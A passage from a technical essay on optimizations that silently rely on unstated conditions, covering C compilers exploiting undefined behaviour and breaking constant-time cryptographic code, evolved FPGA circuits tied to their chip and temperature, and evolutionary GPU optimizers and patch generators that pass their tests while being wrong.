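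With -fwrapv, the 60,000 example must return 3,600,000,000, and the compiler can no longer reduce (*x*\*2)/2 to *x*. The Linux kernel adopted the null-pointer flag after the tun flaw. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared four projects in 2012. Linux disabled all the undefined-behaviour optimizations that GCC had flags for, the FreeBSD kernel and Postgres disabled some, and the Apache web server disabled none because its developers had chosen to fix the code instead.

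A flag makes the source code depend on the command that builds it. If someone copies a function from a project that uses -fwrapv into one that doesn't, the flag becomes a hidden condition. Another compiler may also lack the flag or interpret it differently. IBM's and Intel's compilers offered no way to turn off the overflow optimizations, and a related flag, -fno-strict-overflow, had different meanings in GCC and Clang. Neither GCC nor Clang had a flag for division by zero, oversized shifts or uninitialized variables. Both compilers can also insert run-time checks that catch some undefined operations, but only on the inputs the program is run with.

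### Whether the speed justifies the risk

In 2007, a user complained in a bug report that GCC had deleted an overflow check like x + 100 < x, and predicted "MAJOR SECURITY ISSUES in ALL MANNER OF CODE". A GCC developer replied, "I am sorry that you wrote broken code to begin with", and added that GCC would not change. Both had a point, because the C standard permits the deletion but the programmer plainly didn't want it.

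The dispute is largely about how much faster the assumption makes programs. In a 2015 exchange on the LLVM developers' mailing list, Hal Finkel wrote that LLVM exploits undefined behaviour because this helps it optimize real programs and shrink the generated code. Wallace (2015), in *C as used/implemented in practice*, replied that the gain was practically never more than a few percent. Sonnenberger (2015) called that "blatantly wrong" and gave the example of oversized shifts, which would need extra instructions in frequently executed code if the compiler had to define them. According to another reply in the thread, almost all loop analysis depends on knowing what is undefined.

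Compilers can better optimize a loop that runs while *i* ≤ *n* if they assume that signed integers never overflow. If *i* is a signed 32-bit integer that may wrap and *n* is the largest such integer, the loop never ends, so the compiler can't calculate the number of iterations. On a 64-bit processor, the program must also convert *i* to 64 bits in every iteration before using it as an array index. Assuming no overflow removes both problems. In *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, Popescu and Lopes (2025) report a gain of up to 40% from dropping the conversion in a simple loop on some processors.

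Whole programs gain much less. Wang, Chen and colleagues compiled the 12 programs of the SPECint 2006 benchmark with flags that disabled three groups of these optimizations, and only two slowed down noticeably. One, hmmer, lost 7.2% with GCC and 9.0% with Clang, mainly because of a 32-bit loop counter. The other, libquantum, lost 6.3% and 11.8% because the compiler had to reload the loop's limit from memory on each iteration. Changing the counter's type in hmmer and copying the limit into a variable in libquantum restored the speed without the assumption, but somebody had to find the right line and edit it.

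Popescu and Lopes ran a much larger experiment. They identified 18 kinds of undefined behaviour that LLVM exploits and used 18 settings, 12 of them new, to switch each one off separately. They compiled 24 programs totalling 7.3 million lines of code and ran 129 performance tests on Intel, AMD and ARM servers. They treated differences of up to 2% as noise. They also repeated the experiment with link-time optimization, in which the compiler analyzes all of a program's files together instead of one at a time.

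The average effect was small, even with all 18 kinds switched off at once. It was larger on ARM than on Intel and AMD, whose processors can often execute a few extra instructions at no cost in time. With link-time optimization, the ARM programs even became faster on average when the compiler exploited less undefined behaviour. Popescu and Lopes then traced the causes of 12 notable changes:

| What would recover the lost speed | Cases | Change in speed |
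|---|---|---|
| Link-time optimization | 2 | −13% in both |
| Small or moderate improvements to LLVM | 5 | −2.1% to −4.2% |
| No standard compiler technique | 2 | −3% and −4% |
| Fixing a bug in the program | 1 | −1% |
| Nothing, since the program became faster | 2 | +3% and +7% |

The 13% losses occurred in simdjson, a JSON parsing library. LLVM normally assumes that the object a C++ function works on is valid memory, which lets it move a read out of a loop. Without that assumption, it repeats the read on every iteration unless link-time optimization shows that the memory is valid. The 7% gain, in the image library jpegxl, came from an accident of memory layout rather than from undefined behaviour as such. Some added checks shifted a busy loop to a better position in memory, the kind of effect that Mytkowicz and colleagues had measured.

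Sonnenberger's example turned out not to be serious. Forcing shift amounts into range slowed the compression program zstd by 2.1%, but the extra instruction does not slow x86 code directly, because x86's shift instruction already does this. The slowdown arose because counting the extra instruction led LLVM not to copy a small function into its caller. The argument about loops had more support. Without the assumption that pointer arithmetic stays in bounds, LLVM could not vectorize a frequently executed loop in jpegxl, which slowed the program by 4%. Newer versions of LLVM can vectorize some similar loops by adding a run-time check.

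One of the two unrecoverable losses, the 4%, came from assumptions that simdjson's programmers had written into the source, which makes it a case of specialization rather than a hidden condition. Their code checks a string in one loop and tells the compiler to assume it is valid in the next. LLVM could prove 13 of the 30 such statements by itself, and the other 17 became run-time checks.

Critics replied that the experiment did not switch off every assumption compilers make about undefined behaviour. A commenter called pcwalton, in the discussion thread *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs* (2025), gave the example of a function that sets a variable *i* to 0, writes 5 just past the end of a three-element array, and then returns *i*. Compilers make the function return 0, on the assumption that the stray write can't have changed *i*. Popescu and Lopes left such assumptions in place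 because guarding every memory access would slow programs greatly. Without them, a compiler would have to allow for almost any array write changing almost any variable, and the slowdown could be far larger than the study measured.

Another objection in the thread was that link-time optimization can recover lost speed but isn't guaranteed to, and that a change elsewhere in the program can easily undo the effect. Popescu and Lopes caution that they probably missed some uses of undefined behaviour and that 24 programs don't cover every field. They also tested only on servers. Small embedded processors might lose more speed because they have less capacity to absorb extra instructions.

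Even so, the measurements support Wallace's "few percent" for typical programs and the 18 kinds of behaviour tested, though not for every program. A 13% difference would matter a great deal to a company that runs simdjson all day. Avoiding undefined behaviour in the source can also slow a program. One poster in the newsgroup thread *Re: Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C* estimated that rewriting Gforth, an implementation of the Forth language, to avoid it entirely would make the program more than three times slower.

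### Code that must take constant time

A compiler can also damage a program that contains no undefined behaviour, if the programmer relies on a property that the C standard doesn't express, such as running time. An attacker who can observe how long cryptographic code takes, or which memory it uses, may work out the secret key. Programmers therefore write "constant-time" code, which avoids branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets.

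To choose between *x* and *y* according to a secret bit, for example, they don't write an "if" statement. They build a mask that is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, then compute

(*x* AND mask) OR (*y* AND NOT mask)

The processor executes the same instructions either way. But an LLVM component called InstCombine, which simplifies arithmetic, recognizes the pattern and replaces it with a single "select" operation. A later stage translates this for the target processor, sometimes into a harmless conditional move on 64-bit x86, but into a branch on RISC-V and MIPS. The new code returns the right value for every input (*f(x)* = *g(x)*), so an ordinary equivalence check would pass it. Compiler flags that define undefined behaviour don't help, because this code contains no undefined behaviour.

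Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often this happens. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, at seven optimization levels and for six processor architectures. Their tool ran each cryptographic function eight times with different keys and everything else fixed, including the random numbers. It then compared the instructions executed and the memory addresses used. Any difference had to come from the key. They used a handmade list to filter out leaks already in the source code.

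Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled successfully, 429 (7.5%) contained at least one compiler-introduced branch that depended on a secret. In 368 (6.4%), a memory address depended on a secret, and some binaries had both faults. These figures don't measure how many binaries an attacker could break, because some of the leaks may reveal only a single bit or nothing useful. On the other hand, eight runs can miss a leak that appears only with unusual keys.

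One of the affected libraries was HACL\*, whose source code had been formally verified to be free of such leaks. LLVM versions 13 to 15 added secret-dependent branches to it on RISC-V and 32-bit x86 at every optimization level except O0. The proof covered the source code, so it held for the compiled program only if the compiler preserved the property. The researchers found more affected binaries on less common processors and with newer compilers. Even at O0, GCC added a secret-dependent branch to the Botan library on MIPS and 32-bit x86.

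Developers can avoid the compiler by writing critical routines in assembly language, but they must then write and check them for each processor. Some special compilers preserve constant-time behaviour, but they support few processors, and Linux distributions build their packages with GCC and LLVM. Most libraries therefore depend on source patterns that current compilers happen to preserve. Schneider and colleagues found one such pattern in a widely copied implementation of Poly1305, a method for authenticating messages. Every compiler they tried preserved it, but when they made innocuous changes to the source, such as moving the selection step into its own function, compilers again produced code whose execution depended on the secret.

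## Evolved circuits that depend on their chip and temperature

In some evolved circuits, the output depends on timing, which varies with temperature and from chip to chip. A compiler that breaks constant-time code, by contrast, changes the program's running time but not its output.

An evolutionary algorithm starts with random candidates, keeps the ones that score best, and produces new candidates by combining and randomly changing them. For circuits, the score can come from a simulation or measurements on real hardware, often an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip with a grid of logic cells. Bits in its memory set what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to, so a computer can build a new circuit by loading new bits.

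### Thompson's tone discriminator

The best-known case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the circuit, which distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 64 by 64 cells. Each cell took 18 configuration bits, so each candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits.

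A clock would make the task trivial, because the circuit could count ticks during each cycle of the tone. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought 100 such cells could not perform the task.

To score a candidate, the equipment loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each tone. If *i* is the integrator's reading for one tone, the score was, up to a constant factor,

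| *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz tones) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz tones) |

This rewards any difference in average output voltage between the tones, and the absolute value lets either tone produce the higher average. The constants *k*₁ = 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30,527.973 give a score of zero to a circuit that only copies its input. When both constants were 1, small errors in the integrator made copying look slightly useful, and the search got stuck on circuits that did this. Earlier experiments that checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold also failed, probably because they did not reward small improvements.

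The population had 50 members. Each generation kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. The output of the best member developed as follows:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
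| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No more spikes |
| 5,000 | No visible change |

The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones. At the intermediate stages, the output waveforms would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer", in Thompson's words. A logic gate is a small group of transistors with high amplification, which normally drives its output fully on or fully off. The score didn't require the gates to work that way inside the circuit, so they could act as analog components.

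### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson first deleted every cell that had no chain of wires and cells leading to the output. This removed about half of them. He then looked for cells whose behaviour made no difference, by clamping them, which means fixing a cell's output at a constant 0 or 1. A program repeated these steps:

1. Pick a cell at random and clamp it to a random value.
2. Measure the circuit's score.
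3. Leave the clamp in place if the score has not dropped, and remove it otherwise.

The program measured for longer than the evolution had, but it still missed some effects. Clamping any one cell in the top-left corner lowered the score too little to detect, although clamping all of them noticeably hurt performance. For those cells, Thompson watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

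Thirty-two cells contributed to the circuit's behaviour. Some cells mattered even though they had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, although no neighbour used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

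Someone checking only the circuit diagram would have concluded that these cells were irrelevant, just as a solver's proof leaves out a register that nobody listed. Clamping is a test on the real chip, so it doesn't require a complete diagram. It shows which parts the circuit depends on, but not which temperatures or chips it needs.

### Changing the temperature and the position

During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 31.2 °C it had a comfortable margin, since the output was a steady 5 V for every tested frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 V below 1.6 kHz, with a mixture of the two in between.

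Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 V at 43.0 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 V at 23.5 °C. The lower temperature is less than 3 degrees outside the range the population had been exposed to. Both conditions can easily occur in an ordinary room, so *D*, the conditions met in use, would probably extend beyond *V* for almost any product.

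Thompson expected the circuit to depend on its particular chip as well, since nominally identical chips differ slightly in their delays and capacitances. He loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, and the score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%. But another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best member lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly.

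The dependence on position was therefore real but easy to repair, at least for someone who still had the population and the test equipment, which a user with only the best circuit would have lacked. As a remedy, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

### The popular version

Retellings often make the circuit more fragile than the experiment showed. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) is a typical example:

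| Popular version | Thompson's 1997 paper |
|---|---|
| The circuit used 37 cells | It used 32 |
| Disabling any one of five unconnected cells destroyed its ability to tell the tones apart | One such cell had a severe effect, while those in the top-left corner had small ones |
| The circuit did not work reliably on other chips of the same type | Thompson moved it only within one chip, where its score fell by about 7% |

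The five extra cells in the popular count may be the unconnected ones, added to the 32. Later tests found that the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same type, so the popular story is right in substance about other chips, but the 1997 experiment is not evidence for it.

### Why timing varies

In a conventional digital circuit, a clock makes each stage wait until its inputs have settled. A slightly slower cell does not change the result as long as the slowest signal still arrives before the next tick. Designers can therefore state a condition for correct operation that covers every chip within the manufacturer's limits.

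An unclocked circuit can keep time only through its own signal delays and capacitances. Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) deliberately used these effects in *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*. On a modern Xilinx chip, they evolved a network of 100 cells that outputs each bit three steps after receiving it. The network reached 100% accuracy in under 250 generations without any conventional memory, because capacitance and signal delays hold the earlier bits. The researchers report no test at another temperature or on another chip.

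Signal delays in an FPGA vary with temperature and with position on the chip. *A 26 ps RMS time-to-digital converter core for Spartan-6 FPGAs* (2013) describes an experiment with ring oscillators, loops in which a signal circulates at a frequency that depends on the delay. Warming the chip by 15 °C lowered the frequency by about 1.3%, and two oscillators at different places on the chip ran at consistently different speeds. *NonSense* (2026) covers a wider range, from 0 to 80 °C, with 79 delay sensors spread over an FPGA. In some places signals travelled faster as the chip got hotter, contrary to the usual expectation, so a single correction for the whole chip would not work.

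Changes of about 1% are too small to explain Thompson's result directly. At 31.2 °C his circuit gave a steady 5 V for all tones above 4.5 kHz, but at 43.0 °C even his faster tone, at 10.4 kHz, was too low to produce that output. The minimum frequency for a steady 5 V had more than doubled over about 12 degrees. Either the circuit greatly amplified small changes in delay, or it relied on something more sensitive to heat. Charge leaking from a capacitance would fit, since leakage currents in silicon typically double about every 10 degrees, but nobody has fully identified the mechanism.

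### Oscillators tied to their surroundings

In *Evolving oscillators in silico*, Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous (1999) describe oscillators they evolved on FPGAs at Bell Labs. The circuits came close to the requested frequencies, but those frequencies were sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip. The researchers considered this a drawback for conventional uses, though perhaps an advantage for hardware meant to adapt.

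The Bell Labs oscillators also depended on how they were measured. Many measuring devices sample a signal at fixed intervals and do not record what happens in between. If a device takes 1,000 samples per second, a signal at 1,100 Hz produces the same samples as one at 100 Hz, an effect called aliasing. The Bell Labs circuits scored well because of aliasing, by oscillating at a multiple of the target frequency. Such a circuit can pass every test on the original equipment, but sampling it at a different rate can reveal that its frequency is wrong.

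Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a circuit that a researcher named Layzell was evolving as an oscillator. The circuit became a radio receiver that picked up the hum of a nearby computer and passed it to the oscilloscope, but it produced no oscillation of its own. It therefore appeared to work only when that computer was present, a condition that no circuit diagram would show.

### Repeating the experiments on modern chips

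Research of this kind largely stopped after Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, because manufacturers kept the configuration formats of later FPGAs secret. It became possible again when programmers worked out the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used the iCE40 to evolve an unclocked oscillator. They scored each circuit by 1/|*f* − *n*|, where *f* is the target frequency and *n* is the number of pulses counted in one second.

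They loaded the best circuit onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced no measurable output. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Changing the temperature of the original chip had similarly drastic effects:

| Condition of the original chip | Behaviour of the evolved oscillator |
|---|---|
| Normal operating temperature | Within about 100 Hz of the target |
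| Heated to 62 °C | Frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, then the output fell to 0 V |
| Refrigerated at 7 °C | No output for several minutes, until the chip approached its normal temperature |

After the heated chip had cooled down, the circuit worked as before, so the heat had done no lasting damage.

Whitley and colleagues also built a simple oscillator by hand, by connecting logic blocks in sequence, and ran it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Changing chips affected the evolved circuit far more than these differences in speed would suggest. But the evolved circuit's frequency was unsteady even on the chip where it evolved. Whitley and colleagues suspect that one second of measurement may have been too short to enforce a steady frequency, so a longer test might have produced a more robust circuit.

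Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) later repeated Thompson's task on an iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* presents an evolved tone discriminator and a set-up that loads over 130 times more configurations per second than previous approaches. The original result therefore did not depend on a peculiarity of a 1990s chip. The higher speed makes it more practical to evolve many circuits and count how many fail elsewhere.

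### NASA's high-temperature tests

NASA wanted electronics that could adapt to extreme environments, so its researchers deliberately raised the temperature of an evolved circuit in a computer simulation. *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics*, published in NASA Tech Briefs in 2004, describes an AND gate evolved for 27 °C. An AND gate should give a high output only when both inputs are high, but this one developed a growing false response as the temperature rose to 180 °C. Evolving the circuit again at 180 °C largely removed this error. Because the test was simulated, the result also depended on how the simulator modeled heat.

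Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, did the same with a real chip, whose configuration bits connect individual transistors. They evolved a rectifier, an amplifier and a filter at room temperature, and all three deteriorated at temperatures between 230 and 280 °C. The filter was supposed to pass a 1 kHz tone and suppress a 10 kHz one. Converted from decibels, its measurements were:

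| Filter | Output/input at 1 kHz | Output/input at 10 kHz | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved and measured at 27 °C | 1.52 | 0.28 | 5.4 |
| Same circuit at 230 °C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Evolved again at 230 °C | 1.14 | 0.52 | 2.2 |

Evolving the circuit again restored most of the signal strength but much less of the filtering. Above 280 °C it could not help, because the chip's switches no longer responded to their control voltages.

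These failures are weak evidence about evolution as a method. Keymeulen and colleagues cite a theoretical limit of about 250 °C for low-voltage silicon devices, so a circuit designed by hand might have failed too. They did not test one for comparison. A tone discriminator that falters at 43 °C is much better evidence that the search introduced a dependence on temperature, since conventional chips routinely run hotter than that.

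### What a few cases can show about frequency

Searches in several laboratories, using different chips, have produced circuits that work only under narrow conditions. These cases don't show what share of evolved circuits are limited in this way. Thompson examined one final circuit in detail, and Whitley and colleagues transferred one. Researchers also chose set-ups without a clock, which made dependence on the hardware likely, and people tend to retell striking failures.

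Even the transfer to three chips supports only a rough estimate of how often that one oscillator fails, and no estimate for other evolved circuits. The oscillator failed on all three chips. The formula for a run of passed tests also works for a run of failures, and here it gives 95% confidence only that the oscillator fails on at least 37% of iCE40 chips.

A Heidelberg study by Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel, *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits*, comes closer to a proper sample. They ran evolution 90 times for each of five logic gates on a chip with programmable transistors, then measured the resulting circuits in 13 ways, six of them on a second chip in a different computer. They counted a circuit as good if its average error stayed below 140 millivolts in all 13 measurements. Some circuits met this standard, so evolved analog circuits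 can survive a change of chip. But those that failed may have done so for reasons unrelated to the second chip. No XOR gate passed, for instance, because even the best of the 90 had an error of 470 millivolts in its original test.

Some of the Heidelberg circuits also depended on the order of their input voltages. In 30 of the 90 runs for each gate, the equipment always raised one input voltage steadily from 0 to 5 V. Many circuits that solved the task under this test did poorly when the same range of voltages came in falling or random order. A logic gate should respond only to its present inputs, but a circuit that retains some trace of the previous voltage can give the right answers as long as the voltages always arrive in the same order.

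## Programs evolved against a test suite

Evolutionary search can also optimize ordinary software. The candidates are programs, the score is running time, and a set of tests determines which candidates stay in the population. Tests leave out operating conditions just as a laboratory at a steady temperature does, but in software one can often trace the missing condition to a line of code.

### How GEVO works

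Liou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *GEVO*, present a tool of that name that speeds up GPU kernels. Clang first translates a kernel into LLVM's internal representation, and GEVO then works on the translated instructions:

1. Make 256 copies of the kernel and apply three random mutations to each.
2. Run the variants on the tests, discard those that fail and time the rest.
3. Keep the fastest variants and produce new ones by mixing their lists of edits.
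4. Give each new variant a 30% chance of a further mutation, then return to step 2.

A GEVO mutation copies, deletes, moves or replaces an instruction, swaps two instructions, or replaces a single operand. A moved instruction often needs a value that doesn't exist at its new position. GEVO then substitutes another value of the same type, or the constant 1.0 if there is none. These repairs don't take the program's purpose into account, so only the tests can keep a faulty mutation out of the final program. Depending on the kernel, 5% to 30% of single mutations pass the tests.

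GEVO made the 13 programs of the Rodinia benchmark suite 49% faster on average. The largest speedup, more than fivefold, was on b+tree. One of its inputs already contained the indices that the kernel was supposed to return, so GEVO removed almost the entire kernel. The final variants also had to pass held-out tests, but these came from the same random generator as the tests used during evolution. If that generator always supplies the answer as an input, which seems likely, running more of its tests would not reveal the problem.

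Another of GEVO's optimizations depends on the hardware. GPU threads run in groups called warps, typically of 32. On the P100, the Nvidia processor used in these experiments, the threads of a warp advance together. In the matrix program lud, each block of threads was exactly one warp, so GEVO could delete a call that made the threads wait for one another. The deletion is safe only if each block is still one warp and the hardware keeps the warp's threads in step. Nvidia's next generation, Volta, can split a warp and schedule the parts separately, so its threads are no longer guaranteed to stay in step.

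While optimizing part of the training code for an image classifier, GEVO also found a variant that did better than the original in short training runs but not in full ones. To save time, the search trained each candidate for only three passes over the data. At that point, the chosen variant had reached 56% accuracy on the training images, compared with 47% for the original. After full training, the original was about one percentage point better on the test images.

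Liou and colleagues warn that GEVO is not intended for applications where correctness is critical, such as the inner loops of aircraft software.

### Boundary checks in a lung simulation

In *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*, Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022) tried GEVO on two scientific programs, ADEPT and SIMCoV. ADEPT aligns DNA or protein sequences to find their most similar stretches. SIMCoV simulates a coronavirus infection spreading through a grid of lung tissue. They used a population of 256 and ran the search for seven days on ADEPT and two on SIMCoV.

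SIMCoV's results vary slightly between runs, even with a fixed random seed. The researchers therefore ran the original program ten times and accepted a variant if its results stayed within a range around the average of those runs. During the search, each variant simulated 2,500 steps on a 100-by-100 grid.

At every step, the program adds up the inflammatory signals from each point's neighbours. Points at the edge have no neighbours on one side, so the program checks for the boundary before it reads. These checks accounted for 31% of the kernel's instructions, although few points lie on the boundary. GEVO removed them, which made the program 20% faster, and the results on the small grid stayed within the accepted range. Reads past the edge probably landed in memory that the program was allowed to read and held harmless values.

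On a grid of 2,500 by 2,500 points, the same variant crashed because it tried to read memory outside its allocation. The researchers then surrounded the grid with extra points so that reads beyond the edge would return 0. This repair used very little extra memory and kept a gain of 14%. The paper's headline figure for SIMCoV, a 29% improvement, appears to include the version that crashes.

Liou and colleagues regard larger held-out tests as a routine part of their method, and the tests worked here. But SIMCoV's developers had used a 10,000 by 10,000 grid, which didn't fit into the GPU's memory, so even the larger test was smaller than a simulation in real use.

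### A synchronization call that nobody can clear

The threads of a warp can exchange data through their private registers, which is fast but requires knowing which threads are still active. According to Liou and colleagues, Nvidia's programming guide tells programmers to use the function ballot\_sync to identify the active threads when the exchange happens inside a branch on Volta processors. The function also makes the warp's threads wait for one another. ADEPT's developers had used it together with a second query function, perhaps out of caution.

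GEVO deleted the call to ballot\_sync. This made ADEPT 4% faster on the V100, a Volta processor, but did not speed it up on the older P100, where the threads already advance together. The edit passed every test, although it violates Nvidia's guide. The researchers could not say when it is safe, because the design of Volta's scheduler is secret.

More test sequences would do little to show whether deleting the call is safe. They vary the data, but the danger comes from the order in which the hardware runs the threads, which may change with the processor or with other code in the kernel. The missing boundary check at least led to a condition that a person could write down. An engineer outside Nvidia has no such condition for the deleted call, and can only follow the guide or take the risk.

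### Evidence that evolved code can generalize

ADEPT's tests were much stronger than SIMCoV's. The search used 30,000 pairs of DNA sequences, and the researchers then checked the final program on 4.6 million held-out pairs, requiring identical results for every pair. If these pairs behave like independent draws, the formula for passing tests gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 1.5 million for sequences from the same source. This is good evidence that the program handles such data correctly, but the program with the deleted synchronization call shows that passing such tests may be little evidence about how a program depends on hardware.

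GEVO's gains also carried over between processors in some cases. An early version of ADEPT that GEVO had optimized for the P100 achieved 99% of the gain on the V100 that GEVO reached by optimizing it for the V100 directly. With the later version, which an expert had already tuned by hand, a small part of the code evolved for the P100 would not run on the V100.

The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks because one edit accounted for nearly all of the early version's roughly thirtyfold gain. That edit removed code in which every thread initialized the same region of memory while the others waited. The code was wasteful on any GPU, and the human expert had removed it too. The small gains in the hand-tuned version depended more on how a particular processor moves data between threads, so they are a harder test of whether evolved code generalizes.

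### Sine functions in a DNA simulation

Liou, Awan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving to Find Optimizations Humans Miss*, extended the study to oxDNA, a program that simulates the motion of DNA molecules. GEVO made it 17.8% faster, and more than half of its 489 edits changed Nvidia's built-in mathematical functions, mostly sine and cosine.

To compute the sine of a large angle *x*, a program first subtracts a multiple of π/2 and works with the small remainder:

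*r* = *x* − *k* · π/2

Rounding errors in this subtraction grow with *x*, so Nvidia's function switches to a slower but more accurate method above 105,615. Most of GEVO's edits to sine and cosine were in the code for that method. The researchers checked the angles that oxDNA passed to sine and found them all below the threshold. Some of the angles passed to cosine were above it, and GEVO left some of the cosine calls unchanged.

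The compiler had inserted a separate copy of the function at each of 55 calls, and GEVO could edit each copy independently, so the result is close to a controlled comparison. GEVO disabled the careful method where the tests passed without it and seems to have kept it where they would have failed. The search therefore fitted each copy to the inputs that the tests happened to send there.

The researchers disabled the method by hand in a separate test program. The error grew only for inputs above 105,615, and the sine function became 54% faster even for small inputs. The validity condition is therefore simple, *x* ≤ 105,615 for positive angles, but it was hidden until somebody looked for it. It is less certain that every oxDNA simulation satisfies this condition, because the held-out test used the same number of DNA building blocks as the search and only ran longer.

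### From 1,394 edits to 17

The best variant of the hand-tuned ADEPT contained 1,394 edits, although the original had only 1,707 instructions. To find the edits that mattered, Liou and colleagues went through them one at a time:

1. Remove the edit and run the program again.
2. If the program fails its tests, restore the edit, because other edits depend on it.
3. If the program loses less than 1% of its speed, leave the edit out for good. Otherwise restore it.

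Seventeen edits remained, and the gain fell only from 28.9% to 28%. The researchers had modified Clang to tag each mutation with its location in the source code, so they could trace the 17 edits to particular lines.

Removing the other edits also makes the program safer. GEVO can change code that the tests never run, where almost any change passes. Discarding an edit restores that piece of the original program, including its handling of any unusual cases. The few remaining edits are the places where the program may have gained speed by relying on a hidden condition.

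The method worked less well on oxDNA, whose gain came from many small edits:

| Program | Smallest gain worth keeping | Edits before and after | Total gain before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEPT, hand-tuned | 1% | 1,394 → 17 | 28.9% → 28% |
| oxDNA | 1% | 489 → 8 | 17.8% → 8% |
| oxDNA | 0.5% | 489 → 101 | 17.8% → 14.3% |

Edits can also depend on one another. In ADEPT, two edits make threads read their neighbours' data from shared memory instead of registers. Both fail without a third edit, which makes every thread write its data to shared memory first. Twelve of the 17 edits interacted, so the researchers tested all 4,096 combinations of those twelve. Each additional edit doubles the number of combinations, and they don't expect the approach to work far beyond 20 edits.

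Isolating an edit doesn't reveal the condition it depends on. In SIMCoV, tracing the edits led to the boundary check, and a person who understood the program could work out the rest. In ADEPT, tracing identified the exact synchronization call but nothing more. One edit remained unexplained. It wrote a value a second time to memory that no later code read, and this made the program 1% faster on the P100.

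### Patches that pass their tests

GEVO's papers describe a few edits in depth but don't count how many test-passing variants were wrong. Research on automated program repair, where a tool searches for a patch that makes failing tests pass, has produced such counts. Researchers say a patch overfits if it passes its tests but is still wrong. Overfitting rates from program repair don't apply directly to optimization, because a repair tool doesn't select for speed and an optimizer starts from a program that already works.

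Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of three tools:

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Passed the tests when rerun properly | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Equivalent to a single deletion of functionality | 104 | 37 | 22 |
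| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Most of the patches had never passed their tests and were counted as successes only because of errors in the testing software. Some test scripts checked only that the program reported a normal exit and ignored its output. For the programming language PHP, the patched version also ran the test script, so a patch that crashed the script could still count as a success.

Of the 181 patches that passed, 12 (7%) were correct, and they fixed only three different bugs. Many of the others deleted a feature that a single test exercised. In the image library libtiff, the tools removed a faulty overflow check, which reopened an old security hole. This change passed because no test required the check to reject anything. Some patches deleted code that initialized memory. The patched program may pass on one machine because the memory happens to contain a suitable value, then fail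 on another.

Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the testing software, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong, and none after they added two more tests. Correct patches for most of these bugs probably lay outside the set of changes GenProg could make. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) also reports that wrong patches that pass the tests are relatively abundant, so a tool that searches no better than at random needs information beyond the tests.

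The benchmark's creators, who include GenProg's developers, concede on their web page, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, that some of the test suites are inadequate for strong claims about correctness, and they thank Qi and colleagues for studying the problem. They also point out that the tests came from the original software projects and that many test suites in practice are no better.

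In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested the repair tools GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) on 998 faulty programs from a beginners' programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one to guide the repair and one to judge it. Both tools overfitted to the guiding tests, more so when those tests covered less of the program. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. The programs were only about 13 to 24 lines long, so this is weak evidence of how the tools would compare with experienced programmers on large systems.

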